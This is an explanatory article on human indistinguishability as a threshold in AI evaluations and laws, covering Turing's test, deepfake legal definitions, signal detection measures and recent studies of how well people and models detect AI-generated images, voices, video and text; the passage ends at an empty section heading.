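# Using human indistinguishability as a threshold in AI evaluations and rules

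## What does it mean to use human indistinguishability as a threshold?

AI output meets a human-indistinguishability threshold when people cannot tell it from genuine material, or would take it for genuine. Genuine material means photographs, recordings, text or conversation from real people and events. Researchers use such thresholds to decide whether an AI system has passed an evaluation, and legislators use them to decide which AI output a law covers.

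UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a language model at the same time, then decide which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to play a human character, 73 per cent of the time, which the researchers count as passing the Turing test.

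The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish a "digital forgery" of someone without their consent. The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate image, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual.

### Turing's imitation game

The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator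 will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

That question sets a comparative standard. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine does as well as the man when they also go wrong in about 40 out of 100 games with the machine. Turing sets no percentage for this comparison. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland therefore treats the game between man and woman as part of the procedure for scoring the test. He disagrees with a biographer of Turing who had called that game a red herring.

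Later in the paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years computers will play the game so well that an average interrogator will have at most a 70 per cent chance of correctly saying which party is which after five minutes of questioning. Many readers have taken this for the pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30 per cent of its judges. In 2014, for example, people claimed that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition.

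The sentence is a forecast, however. Turing presents it as his own belief, and a few lines later he defends publishing conjectures as long as the writer clearly separates them from proved facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the time allowed and the number of exchanges are all adjustable, and Turing fixed them only for his prediction. He could have been badly wrong about the year 2000 and still have proposed a good test. LSE's *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* calls the sentence a "throwaway remark".

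An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so a machine that interrogators identify correctly 70 per cent of the time is hard to spot but still distinguishable from a human being. Turing also seems not to have treated that level as passing his test. He expected machines to reach it by about 2000, but in 1952, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, he predicted that a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass his unrestricted test.

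Scholars still disagree about how to score the test. Some pass the machine if interrogators identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, a figure taken from Turing. Some ask whether the machine convinces the interrogator that it is the human more often than chance. Others compare the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in Turing's original game, in which the interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman. Turing never said how many games to play or that the game needs a time limit. The claim that a system "passed the Turing test" can therefore refer to quite different results.

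Turing changed the format of his test in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion. Members of a jury question one hidden party at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a real man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. The interrogator in the 1950 version has to decide which of two parties is the machine, but a juror has no such comparison to make and can answer "machine" every time. Turing foresaw that some jurors would do this to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine.

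### Three different tests

People use the word "indistinguishable" loosely, and it can cover three claims that need different evidence.

The strictest claim is that people cannot tell AI output from genuine material. Because this claim is a comparison, establishing it requires showing judges both kinds and finding that their answers are no better than guesses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses wording of this type.

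A claim that people would take an item for real is about that one item, the people who come across it and the setting. It doesn't require a genuine counterpart. The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of claim when it defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Finally, it may be obvious that something is AI. Under the same Act, the provider of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A viewer who is unsure whether something is AI neither finds it obvious in this sense nor takes it for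 real.

The answers can differ when a suspicious viewer sees a convincing fake. For example, a viewer might have read so much about fakes that she distrusts every dramatic picture online. If she sees an AI-generated photograph of a factory fire, with no visible flaws, next to a genuine photograph of a fire, she cannot tell which is which. If she sees the fake alone, she calls it AI rather than taking it for real, but she would have called the genuine photograph AI too. It is also not obvious to her that the picture is AI, because she can point to nothing in it and would admit, if pressed, that she is going on a general suspicion. A researcher who counted only how many such viewers the fake had fooled would conclude that the generator (the AI system that made the picture) was poor, although these viewers cannot tell its pictures from real ones.

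A machine may also fool people who don't suspect it but not people who have been warned. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program of the 1960s, could seem intelligent for quite long periods to ordinary observers who weren't looking for a machine, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, participants knew that one of their two partners was an AI, and they picked ELIZA as the human only about 23 per cent of the time. The interrogator in Turing's test also knows from the start that one party is a machine. Someone who answers a phone call from a cloned voice usually has no such warning, so they may be fooled by output that a forewarned judge would identify without much trouble.

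### Judges, chance and base rates

A judge is anyone whose answers count toward a test's result. This may be a student volunteer, a paid participant on a website or, in a legal rule, an imagined reasonable person. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the "average interrogator" in Turing's forecast is a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgments, rather than one typical individual.

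Accuracy is the share of a judge's answers that are right, and the chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce. The chance level is 50 per cent when a judge must pick the AI item out of a pair, and 25 per cent when there are four items to choose from. Accuracy close to chance is the usual evidence that people cannot tell AI items from human ones. Accuracy far below chance suggests that they notice a difference but misread it. Jones and Bergen's participants were right in only about 27 per cent of their games against GPT-4.5, whereas people who noticed no difference between the human and AI partners would have been right in about half.

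The base rate is the share of all items that are AI. Experimenters often set it at one half, but nobody sets it outside the laboratory, and it affects how likely a judge's label of "AI" or "genuine" is to be correct. Suppose a judge looks at 1,000 pictures and correctly identifies 70 per cent of the AI pictures and 70 per cent of the genuine ones.

| Base rate | AI pictures she calls AI | Genuine pictures she calls AI | Share of her "AI" answers that are right | Accuracy of someone who always answers "real" |
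|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% | 95% |
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 630 | 30 | 95% | 10% |

Her accuracy is 70 per cent in every row. But where AI pictures are rare, almost nine in ten of the pictures she calls "AI" are genuine photographs, and a person who always answers "real" without looking scores higher than she does. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. It also matters that Turing's jury sometimes faced a real man, because a juror who faced only machines could have reached perfect accuracy by always answering "machine".

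### Why draw the line at perception?

The main argument for this threshold is that deception works through what people perceive, so a threshold based on perception singles out the output that can deceive them. The European Commission lists reducing impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud among the purposes of the AI Act's transparency duties. A caller who pretends to be someone's grandson to get money needs the listener to believe the voice. Bergen similarly worries that people will use chatbots to talk others into handing over their social security numbers, voting for a party or buying a product.

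The threshold is also practical because nobody needs access to the model. Judges need only the output and, if they are comparing, some genuine material. Turing designed his game along these lines. He also wanted to allow machines whose builders, having built them largely by experiment, could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, which is a fair description of modern neural networks. A regulator can test a commercial system this way without seeing its code or training data, and a platform can apply the same standard to a picture whose maker never comes forward.

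A perception threshold also does not cover much of the AI output that misleads nobody. The European Commission's examples of what is not a deepfake include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement, and a cartoon of a historical event. Ordinary special effects in a film are also unlikely to count as deepfakes, because the audience does not expect them to be authentic. A rule that required a visible label on everything made with AI would cover all of these, and in most cases viewers would learn nothing new from the label.

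The threshold is difficult to apply because whether output meets it depends partly on who is looking. Jones and Bergen's student participants did slightly better than the people they recruited online, possibly because students could quiz each other about life on their campus. The Commission expects less vigilance from an audience that includes children or elderly people. It accepts that content may be a deepfake even if it would mislead only that part of the foreseeable audience, so whether a clip fits the definition can depend on who is likely to see it.

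Whether people can distinguish AI output from human work also depends on the date. The Commission observes that people find it increasingly hard to know whether they are interacting with an AI system or a human being, so an exchange that was obviously artificial a few years ago might not be today if a newer system conducted it. Experience may have the opposite effect, since viewers who have seen thousands of AI pictures may recognise a style that once fooled them. Suspicion of the kind Turing anticipated in 1952 also affects the result, because suspicious viewers reject more fakes and more genuine photographs without being any better at telling them apart. The same picture can therefore pass at one time and fail at another. Anyone who uses this threshold in an evaluation or a law has to specify whose perception counts and at what time.

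## How can a failure to see the difference be separated from a habit of answering "real"?

A judge may call an AI picture real because she sees no difference between it and a photograph. She may also notice something odd but still answer "real", because she calls a picture AI only when she is nearly certain. A researcher who only counts how many judges a picture fooled can't tell these cases apart. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item, regardless of which answer they favour.

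Radiologists faced this problem before AI pictures existed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall that in 1949 the president of a radiologists' society reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was puzzling until researchers found that part of the cause was response bias, a tendency to favour one answer. Some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal, so they could disagree even when they saw equally well.

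### Hits and false alarms

In a yes/no task, a judge sees one item at a time and says whether it is real or AI. If AI is the signal she is looking for, two numbers completely describe her performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI items she calls AI, so the share she mistakes for real is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items she calls AI.

Finding out whether judges can tell AI pictures from photographs requires both the share of AI pictures they call real and the share of photographs they call real. Judges who call 80 per cent of AI pictures real see no difference if they also call 80 per cent of photographs real, but they do see one if they call 99 per cent of photographs real. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one kind of item and compute an accuracy score.

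### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that every item gives a judge some impression of how artificial it is. These impressions vary. Some photographs look retouched, some AI pictures look ordinary, and the same picture may strike the same person differently on another day. Wixted traces this idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who considered how people compare two slightly different weights. If one weighs 20 grams and the other 18, the lighter will occasionally feel heavier. On this view, a judge who calls a photograph AI need not be guessing, because the photograph may have looked more artificial to her than most AI pictures do.

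The impression each item makes on the judge can be modelled as a point on a line from "looks entirely genuine" on the left to "looks entirely artificial" on the right. Impressions of genuine items form a bell curve along this line. Impressions of AI items form a second bell curve of the same width, which lies further to the right if she can perceive a difference. The two curves usually overlap. She sets a cut-off and answers "AI" to everything to the right of it. H is the share of the AI curve beyond the cut-off, and F is the share of the genuine curve beyond it.

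If she moves the cut-off to the right, she raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer fakes, and moving it to the left does the opposite. She can improve on both only if the curves overlap less, which happens when she gets better at seeing the difference or when the generator gets worse.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe a curve's width. About 68 per cent of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its peak. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell AI items from genuine ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. When c is zero, the judge favours neither answer. When c is positive, she requires more evidence before answering "AI", so she leans towards "real". When c is negative, she leans towards "AI".

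Nobody can observe a judge's impressions directly, but H and F are enough to work out both measures. The calculation uses a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Half of a bell curve lies to the left of its peak, so z(50%) = 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(84%) = 1, and likewise z(16%) = −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. Then:

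d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas follow from the picture. z(H) is how far the cut-off lies to the left of the AI peak, and z(F) is how far it lies to the left of the genuine peak. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives the distance between the peaks. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c, the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint. Published values of c need care because some researchers leave out the minus sign and others treat genuine material as the signal. Either choice reverses the meaning of a positive number.

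### Three judges

Suppose that three judges each look at a large set of pictures, half of them AI.

| Judge | d′ | c | AI items she calls AI (H) | Genuine items she calls AI (F) | AI items she takes for real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Trusting | 1 | +1 | 31% | 7% | 69% | 62% |
| Suspicious | 0 | −1 | 84% | 84% | 16% | 50% |

For the trusting judge, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(7%) is about −1.5. Their difference gives d′ = 1, and their average with the sign reversed gives c = +1. She mistakes more than twice as many fakes for real items as the even-handed judge does, although she can tell the two apart equally well.

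The strictest test is that people cannot tell AI output from genuine material, and the pictures pass it only with the suspicious judge. The trusting judge perceives a difference even though she takes 69 per cent of fakes for real, because she accepts 93 per cent of photographs.

The order changes if the test is whether people would take AI output for real, as in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. The trusting judge takes most of the fakes for real. The even-handed judge takes just under a third for real, so her result depends on what share the test requires. The suspicious judge is rarely fooled, like the distrustful viewer of the factory fire.

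The pictures are not obviously AI to any of the three judges. A bare "AI" answer does not show how sure the judge was, but the curves allow an estimate. A picture counts here as obviously AI if the judge's impression of it implies at least a 95 per cent chance that it is AI. With equal numbers of AI pictures and photographs, fewer than one AI picture in a hundred meets that standard when d′ = 1. None does when d′ = 0, so the suspicious judge's many "AI" answers are not evidence that the pictures looked obviously artificial.

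AI judges show these patterns. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 198 portraits to 19 models that can process images. Claude Opus 4.8 had a criterion of −1.10 and called 87 per cent of all the portraits AI. Llama 4 Maverick had a criterion of +1.45. It accepted 98.5 per cent of the real photographs as real but identified only 9 per cent of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o as AI.

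Accuracy can rank two judges in the opposite order to their sensitivity. Claude Fable 5 had the higher estimated sensitivity (d′ = 3.41) and caught every AI portrait, but it scored 88.6 per cent because it also called 23 per cent of the real photographs AI. GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 but scored 92.8 per cent, with a criterion nearer to zero, meaning less bias towards either answer. The uncertainty ranges of the two d′ values overlap, so the models may be equally sensitive, but the difference in their scores comes from their criteria.

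### Why a score depends on the task

In a two-alternative forced choice, a judge sees one AI item and one genuine item and must say which is which. She can pick whichever looks more artificial, without needing a cut-off for calling an item "real", so a general habit of trust or suspicion doesn't affect her score. Jones and Bergen's participants had to reject one of their two partners every time, so a habit of answering "human" can't explain why they usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human.

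Pairs are also easier to judge than single items. A judge who sees nothing wrong with an AI portrait may still get the answer right if the photograph beside it looks more natural. In the model, she is right whenever the AI item seems more artificial to her than the photograph. The gap between the two impressions averages d′. Because both impressions vary, the gap varies more than either one, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The proportion of correct answers is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share.

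With d′ = 1, this comes to 76 per cent. The same judge would get 69 per cent right in a yes/no task if she favoured neither answer, and less if she favoured one.

| d′ | Correct in a yes/no task, c = 0 | Correct in a yes/no task, c = +1 | Correct in a two-alternative forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 92% |
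| 3 | 93% | 84% | 98% |

One experimenter could thus report 62 per cent and another 76 per cent for the same people and pictures. A reader comparing the two figures directly might conclude that the second experimenter had tested a worse generator.

The difference also matters for Turing's two formats. His forecast of 70 per cent correct in the two-party game corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. If jurors in the 1952 version had the same sensitivity and no bias, and learned as much about each party as the interrogator did, they would be right only about 64 per cent of the time, so the same machine would seem more human.

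Forced choice can have its own bias, however, because an unsure judge may usually pick the first item, or the one on the left. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compares human interrogators with GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same role, and its criterion measures bias towards one of the two positions rather than towards "human" or "AI". GPT-5 showed much less of this bias than GPT-4. Experimenters can put the AI item first in half of the trials so that the habit favours neither kind of item, but the judge will still get some answers wrong because of it and appear less sensitive than she is.

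### What a "real" answer is worth when fakes are rare

How often a "real" answer is correct depends on the base rate of fakes, as it does for an "AI" answer. Suppose the trusting judge looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are fakes. She calls about 35 of the fakes real, along with about 887 of the 950 photographs. Of her 922 "real" answers, 96 per cent are correct, but 95 per cent of the pictures were already genuine, so her answer raises the chance that a picture is genuine by only about one percentage point. If half the pictures were fakes, only 57 per cent of her "real" answers would be correct.

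Leaning towards "real" also makes sense when fakes are rare. If a judge with d′ = 1 knows that one picture in twenty is a fake and wants to be right as often as possible, her best criterion is about +2.9. She will then miss more than 99 per cent of the fakes and be right 95 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than answering "real" every time. People who accept nearly everything they see online may be acting reasonably, given how weak their evidence is, although this policy ignores that some mistakes do more harm than others.

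*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* provides a real example involving "AI" answers. Participants were warned that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, and exactly one was. Among those who selected a single video, 39 per cent chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing, while the other 61 per cent chose a genuine video.

### Do people lean towards "real"?

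A reader can tell which way judges lean without calculating c. If judges are right about genuine items more often than about AI items, they lean towards "real" and c is positive. If they are right about AI items more often, they lean towards "AI" and c is negative.

Many older experiments found that people leaned towards answering "real". *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested whether people accept videos as authentic until they find clear evidence of tampering, or have heard so much about deepfakes that they doubt authentic videos. The 210 participants each watched 16 short videos and were told beforehand that each video had a 50 per cent chance of being a deepfake. They mistook deepfakes for authentic videos more often than the reverse. Since they knew the odds, a belief that fakes are rare is a poor explanation. Some participants read a warning about the harm deepfakes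 can do, and others could earn a £3 bonus for a correct answer, but neither group was more accurate.

*Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* summarises results showing that people accepted true recordings as real 60 to 75 per cent of the time, and high-quality deepfakes at a similar rate. If both rates were two-thirds, d′ would be zero and c about +0.4. Such viewers would lean towards "real" and also be unable to see the difference, so correcting their bias would not make them better at detecting deepfakes.

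Other studies have found similar results. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found significantly higher accuracy on real faces than on deepfakes, although results varied widely between studies. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports the same difference for videos. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants who rated how likely posts were to be AI-generated leaned towards "human-made", most strongly for social media posts.

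People also lean towards answering "real" in live conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged 31.7 per cent of the AI teammates and 27.6 per cent of the human teammates to be AI. These rates give a d′ of 0.117, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

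Yan and colleagues describe the bias as slight, but they measured it with β, an older statistic that depends on sensitivity as well as on the cut-off. When d′ is close to zero, β stays close to its neutral value of 1 even if the judge strongly favors one answer. The same hit and false-alarm rates give c = +0.54, about half the value for the trusting judge in the table. Part of this bias comes from "not sure" answers, which count as a failure to say "AI", but without them c is still about +0.37. These participants had little reason to expect machines in their groups, which may have made them reluctant to label anyone as AI.

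Some recent samples show no such lean. In the human data that Kim and colleagues reanalysed, 1,667 adults who judged AI portraits had a criterion close to zero at every age. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found a mild lean towards "AI" among 32 US intelligence analysts. Before training, the analysts were right about 77 to 78 per cent of AI images but only 61 to 67 per cent of genuine ones. Both groups knew they were taking a detection test, and the analysts' work may have made them wary. The evidence does not support a single correction for every result, so researchers have to measure the criterion for each group of judges and each kind of material.

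Kamali and colleagues note that earlier training courses often helped people to catch fakes but also made them reject more genuine images. In one experiment, accuracy on AI faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points while accuracy on real faces fell by 5. A trainer who tested people only on fakes would mistake some of this added suspicion for better detection. After half an hour of instruction, the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved by only −0.12, a shift towards "AI" that was not statistically significant. Most of their improvement therefore came from seeing the difference better.

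### Where the model can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes when the judge moves her cut-off, even though she sees the difference as well as before. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-width assumption as particularly doubtful, and a yes/no task provides no way to check it.

Measuring d′ at a single cut-off can hide a real difference. Imagine a generator that produces some pictures with glaring faults and others that look more natural than most photographs. The AI curve might then have the same peak as the genuine curve but be twice as wide. A judge who put her cut-off at the shared peak would call half of each kind AI and score d′ = 0. If she moved it to the right by two standard deviations of the genuine curve, she would call 16 per cent of the AI pictures AI, but only 2 per cent of the photographs, and score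 d′ = 1. A test at the first cut-off would suggest that people cannot tell this generator's pictures from photographs, although the worst of them are easy to spot.

Experimenters can guard against this by asking for a confidence rating, for example from 1 ("definitely real") to 6 ("definitely AI"). Each boundary between two ratings acts as a separate cut-off with its own H and F. Plotting H against F for every cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve equals the proportion of correct answers that the judge should achieve in a two-alternative forced choice. This measure does not require the distributions for real and AI items to have the same width.

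Researchers can also shift the criterion deliberately and check whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge whether texts came from humans or AI, and told them that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI. If the theory describes the models well, this should change how readily they answer "AI" but not how well they separate the two kinds of text.

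Perfect scores are also a problem, because a judge who catches every fake has H = 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the judge's totals, and one item to the number of each kind, before calculating the rates. The choice of remedy can greatly change the results. Claude Fable 5's perfect detection of AI portraits gave a d′ of 5.50 and a criterion of −2.00 without this correction, and 3.41 and −0.97 with it. The correction also limits d′ in short tests, so a person who makes no mistakes on ten AI and ten genuine images gets only about 3.4, however easy she found them. Wixted advises researchers who see many perfect scores to fix the procedure first, since the task may be too easy or too short.

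Pooling answers from different judges can also mislead. Suppose two judges both have d′ = 2, but one has a criterion of +1 and the other −1. If a researcher pools their answers before calculating, the hit rate is 74 per cent and the false-alarm rate 26 per cent, which gives d′ = 1.28 and c = 0. The pooled result shows no bias and lower sensitivity than either judge has. Pooling judges with different cut-offs therefore makes AI output look harder to detect than it is, which favours a developer who wants to claim that nobody can tell the difference.

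Calculating d′ for each person avoids this distortion but requires enough answers from each. Yan and colleagues did this to check whether their sample included a few good detectors, and found that individual values clustered around zero. But each participant had judged only two teammates on average, which makes it hard to distinguish a skilled detector from a lucky guesser.

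## How well can people tell AI output from genuine material today?

In most recent experiments, people do only a little better than chance. When half the items are AI-generated, they usually answer correctly between 55 and 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25 to 1.35 if they favour neither answer. With some voice clones, however, listeners' accuracy is close to chance.

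People did slightly worse in older studies. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5 per cent, and accuracy was highest for audio, at 62 per cent, according to the summary in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). The pooled papers date from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the generators people use now. The average also depends on which fakes the experimenters chose.

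### Still images and faces

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran an online quiz in which players saw 15 images, one at a time, and said whether each was real. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments by some 12,500 people from one week in August 2024. The AI images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion and several other generators, and the team included some with visible faults to make the mixture realistic. Players were right 62 per cent of the time.

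About two-thirds of the images players saw were AI-generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 68 per cent. Players could nevertheless see some difference. They called 63 per cent of the AI images AI, but only about 40 per cent of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Only three images in the quiz misled more than 80 per cent of players, and all three were genuine. The most misleading was a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which under 13 per cent of players accepted as real. Its colours look unnatural, and a fast shutter has frozen a helicopter's rotor blades.

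Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a harder test. Pavão started with captioned photographs of men and women, used the captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 users were right 54 per cent of the time, with a d′ of about 0.2. This is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because the test used only one generator and the best of several attempts.

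In a much larger experiment, however, people could usually tell AI images from photographs. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people. They chose 450 AI images from more than 3,000, dropping those that looked artificial at first glance. Participants still correctly identified 76 per cent of the AI images and 74 per cent of the photographs, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*. The researchers used older generators than Pavão did, and their pictures included groups and busy scenes, which give a generator more chances to make a mistake.

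How well people spot AI-generated faces depends heavily on the generator. Microsoft's players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, but they got fewer than half right when the faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. Some experimenters have found that people judge such faces real more often than they do photographs of real faces. Roca and colleagues plausibly suggest that people learn to recognise the studio polish of many newer generators, which developers tune to produce attractive pictures, whereas the older networks learned from ordinary snapshots. Stockner and colleagues' pooled analysis of deepfake faces found that people were only 62.2 per cent accurate even in experiments designed to improve detection.

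### Voices

Voice clones, which imitate a particular speaker, provide some of the best evidence that people cannot tell AI output from genuine material. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each. Fifty listeners heard the clones and the real speakers, one sentence at a time, and judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was 0.10, which did not differ significantly from zero.

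In a second experiment, the d′ for clones was 0.13, this time significantly different from zero. The two values are almost the same, so the difference in significance doesn't show that only the second group of listeners could detect clones. In both experiments, the listeners' sensitivity was so low that it would hardly help them on the telephone.

Synthetic voices that did not imitate anyone were easier to detect, with a d′ of 1.30. Convincing fakes also made listeners doubt genuine recordings. Listeners called 81 per cent of the 40 real voices human when the alternatives were these generic voices, but only 62 per cent of the same real voices when the alternatives were clones.

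In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same company's cloning service as Lavan and colleagues, but their listeners were better at telling clones from real voices. The 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of clones and 67.4 per cent of real voices, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. The study cloned 220 speakers, but from only two short recordings each. Some of its clips were also longer or unscripted, which made the judgments easier. Lavan and colleagues used short scripted sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both kinds of recording, so their listeners had fewer clues.

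People did better again in a test with a wider range of systems. In an online game, Müller and Choong played English speech from 138 synthesis and voice-conversion systems to 1,768 people, who were right 68.7 per cent of the time. They identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes and 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, so they leaned slightly towards answering "AI". Speech from commercial services was the hardest to detect, at 61.3 per cent.

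### Video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed each of 973 US adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips were filmed and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5 per cent of the clips correctly. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart was modest (d′ = 0.66), and they had almost no bias towards calling clips real or AI-generated (criterion = 0.02).

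An average can hide large differences between generators. *DF26* (2026), subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, tests silent five-second clips of people talking. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and wrongly called 24 per cent of the real clips fake. This gives a d′ of about 0.8, slightly better than for everyday scenes. The subtitle fits only one of the ten generator settings, a version of the LTX model that animates a still photograph. Participants called 25.2 per cent of those clips fake, nearly the same rate as for real clips. But with only 107 answers, the true figure could plausibly be between 17 and 34 per cent, so a small difference remains possible.

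An earlier LTX model produced the opposite result. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers identified 79 per cent of the clips it had animated from still images, but only 43 per cent of those Veo 3 had made from text. They conclude that viewers tend to assume videos are synthetic. Their overall figures suggest a slight lean towards judging videos real, since viewers were right about 64 per cent of real clips and 57 per cent of AI clips. The conclusion fits natural scenery better, because viewers called about half of the real scenery clips AI.

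### Text

In *TURING*, the broadest of the recent text studies, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to judge whether texts were written by humans or language models. The 500 texts covered ten genres, and half were by humans. About 59 per cent of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks were correct, which implies a d′ of roughly 0.5. Readers were slightly biased towards answering "human" and found structured, factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres.

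Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, who placed each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Average scores for the two kinds of text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .38).

A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a fairly large one, depending on how many judgments there are of each kind. In this study, about 98 per cent of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. The margin of error would then be about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so readers might really be able to score about 57 per cent in an unbiased yes/no task. Kalashnikova and colleagues'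 readers scored 59 per cent, which counts as above chance.

However, the published statistics suggest a different split. The reported test result and effect size are consistent only if at least about a fifth of the judgments were of human texts. In that case, the margin would be nearer 0.1 and the case for a negligible difference would be much stronger. Other figures also conflict. Each participant supposedly judged at least five texts, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each. The comparison between language models implies 2,355 judgments of machine text alone, which is more than the study's total. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the test cannot show how small the difference is.

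Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate (r = .35). They may have been better at seeing the difference, or just more suspicious. When nearly every text is machine-written, a reader can be accurate simply by answering "machine" more often. The correlation cannot separate these explanations, so it does not necessarily contradict the study's main conclusion that people cannot tell the difference.

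The same problem affects the split between "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings, and "Believers", who gave everything high ones. The labels describe where people set their cut-off, so both groups could have a d′ of zero. Pooling the two groups' ratings also widens the spread of scores, which makes any difference between human and machine texts look smaller in standard deviations than it is for an individual reader.

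The data indicate that readers did not find this machine text obviously artificial. Average scores for all six language models were close to the middle of the scale, and small models that anyone can download did about as well as GPT-4o. All six models are now old. Showing that people cannot tell machine text from human text would require enough human texts to measure each reader's d′, and an equivalence test to show that any remaining difference is small.

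### Live conversation

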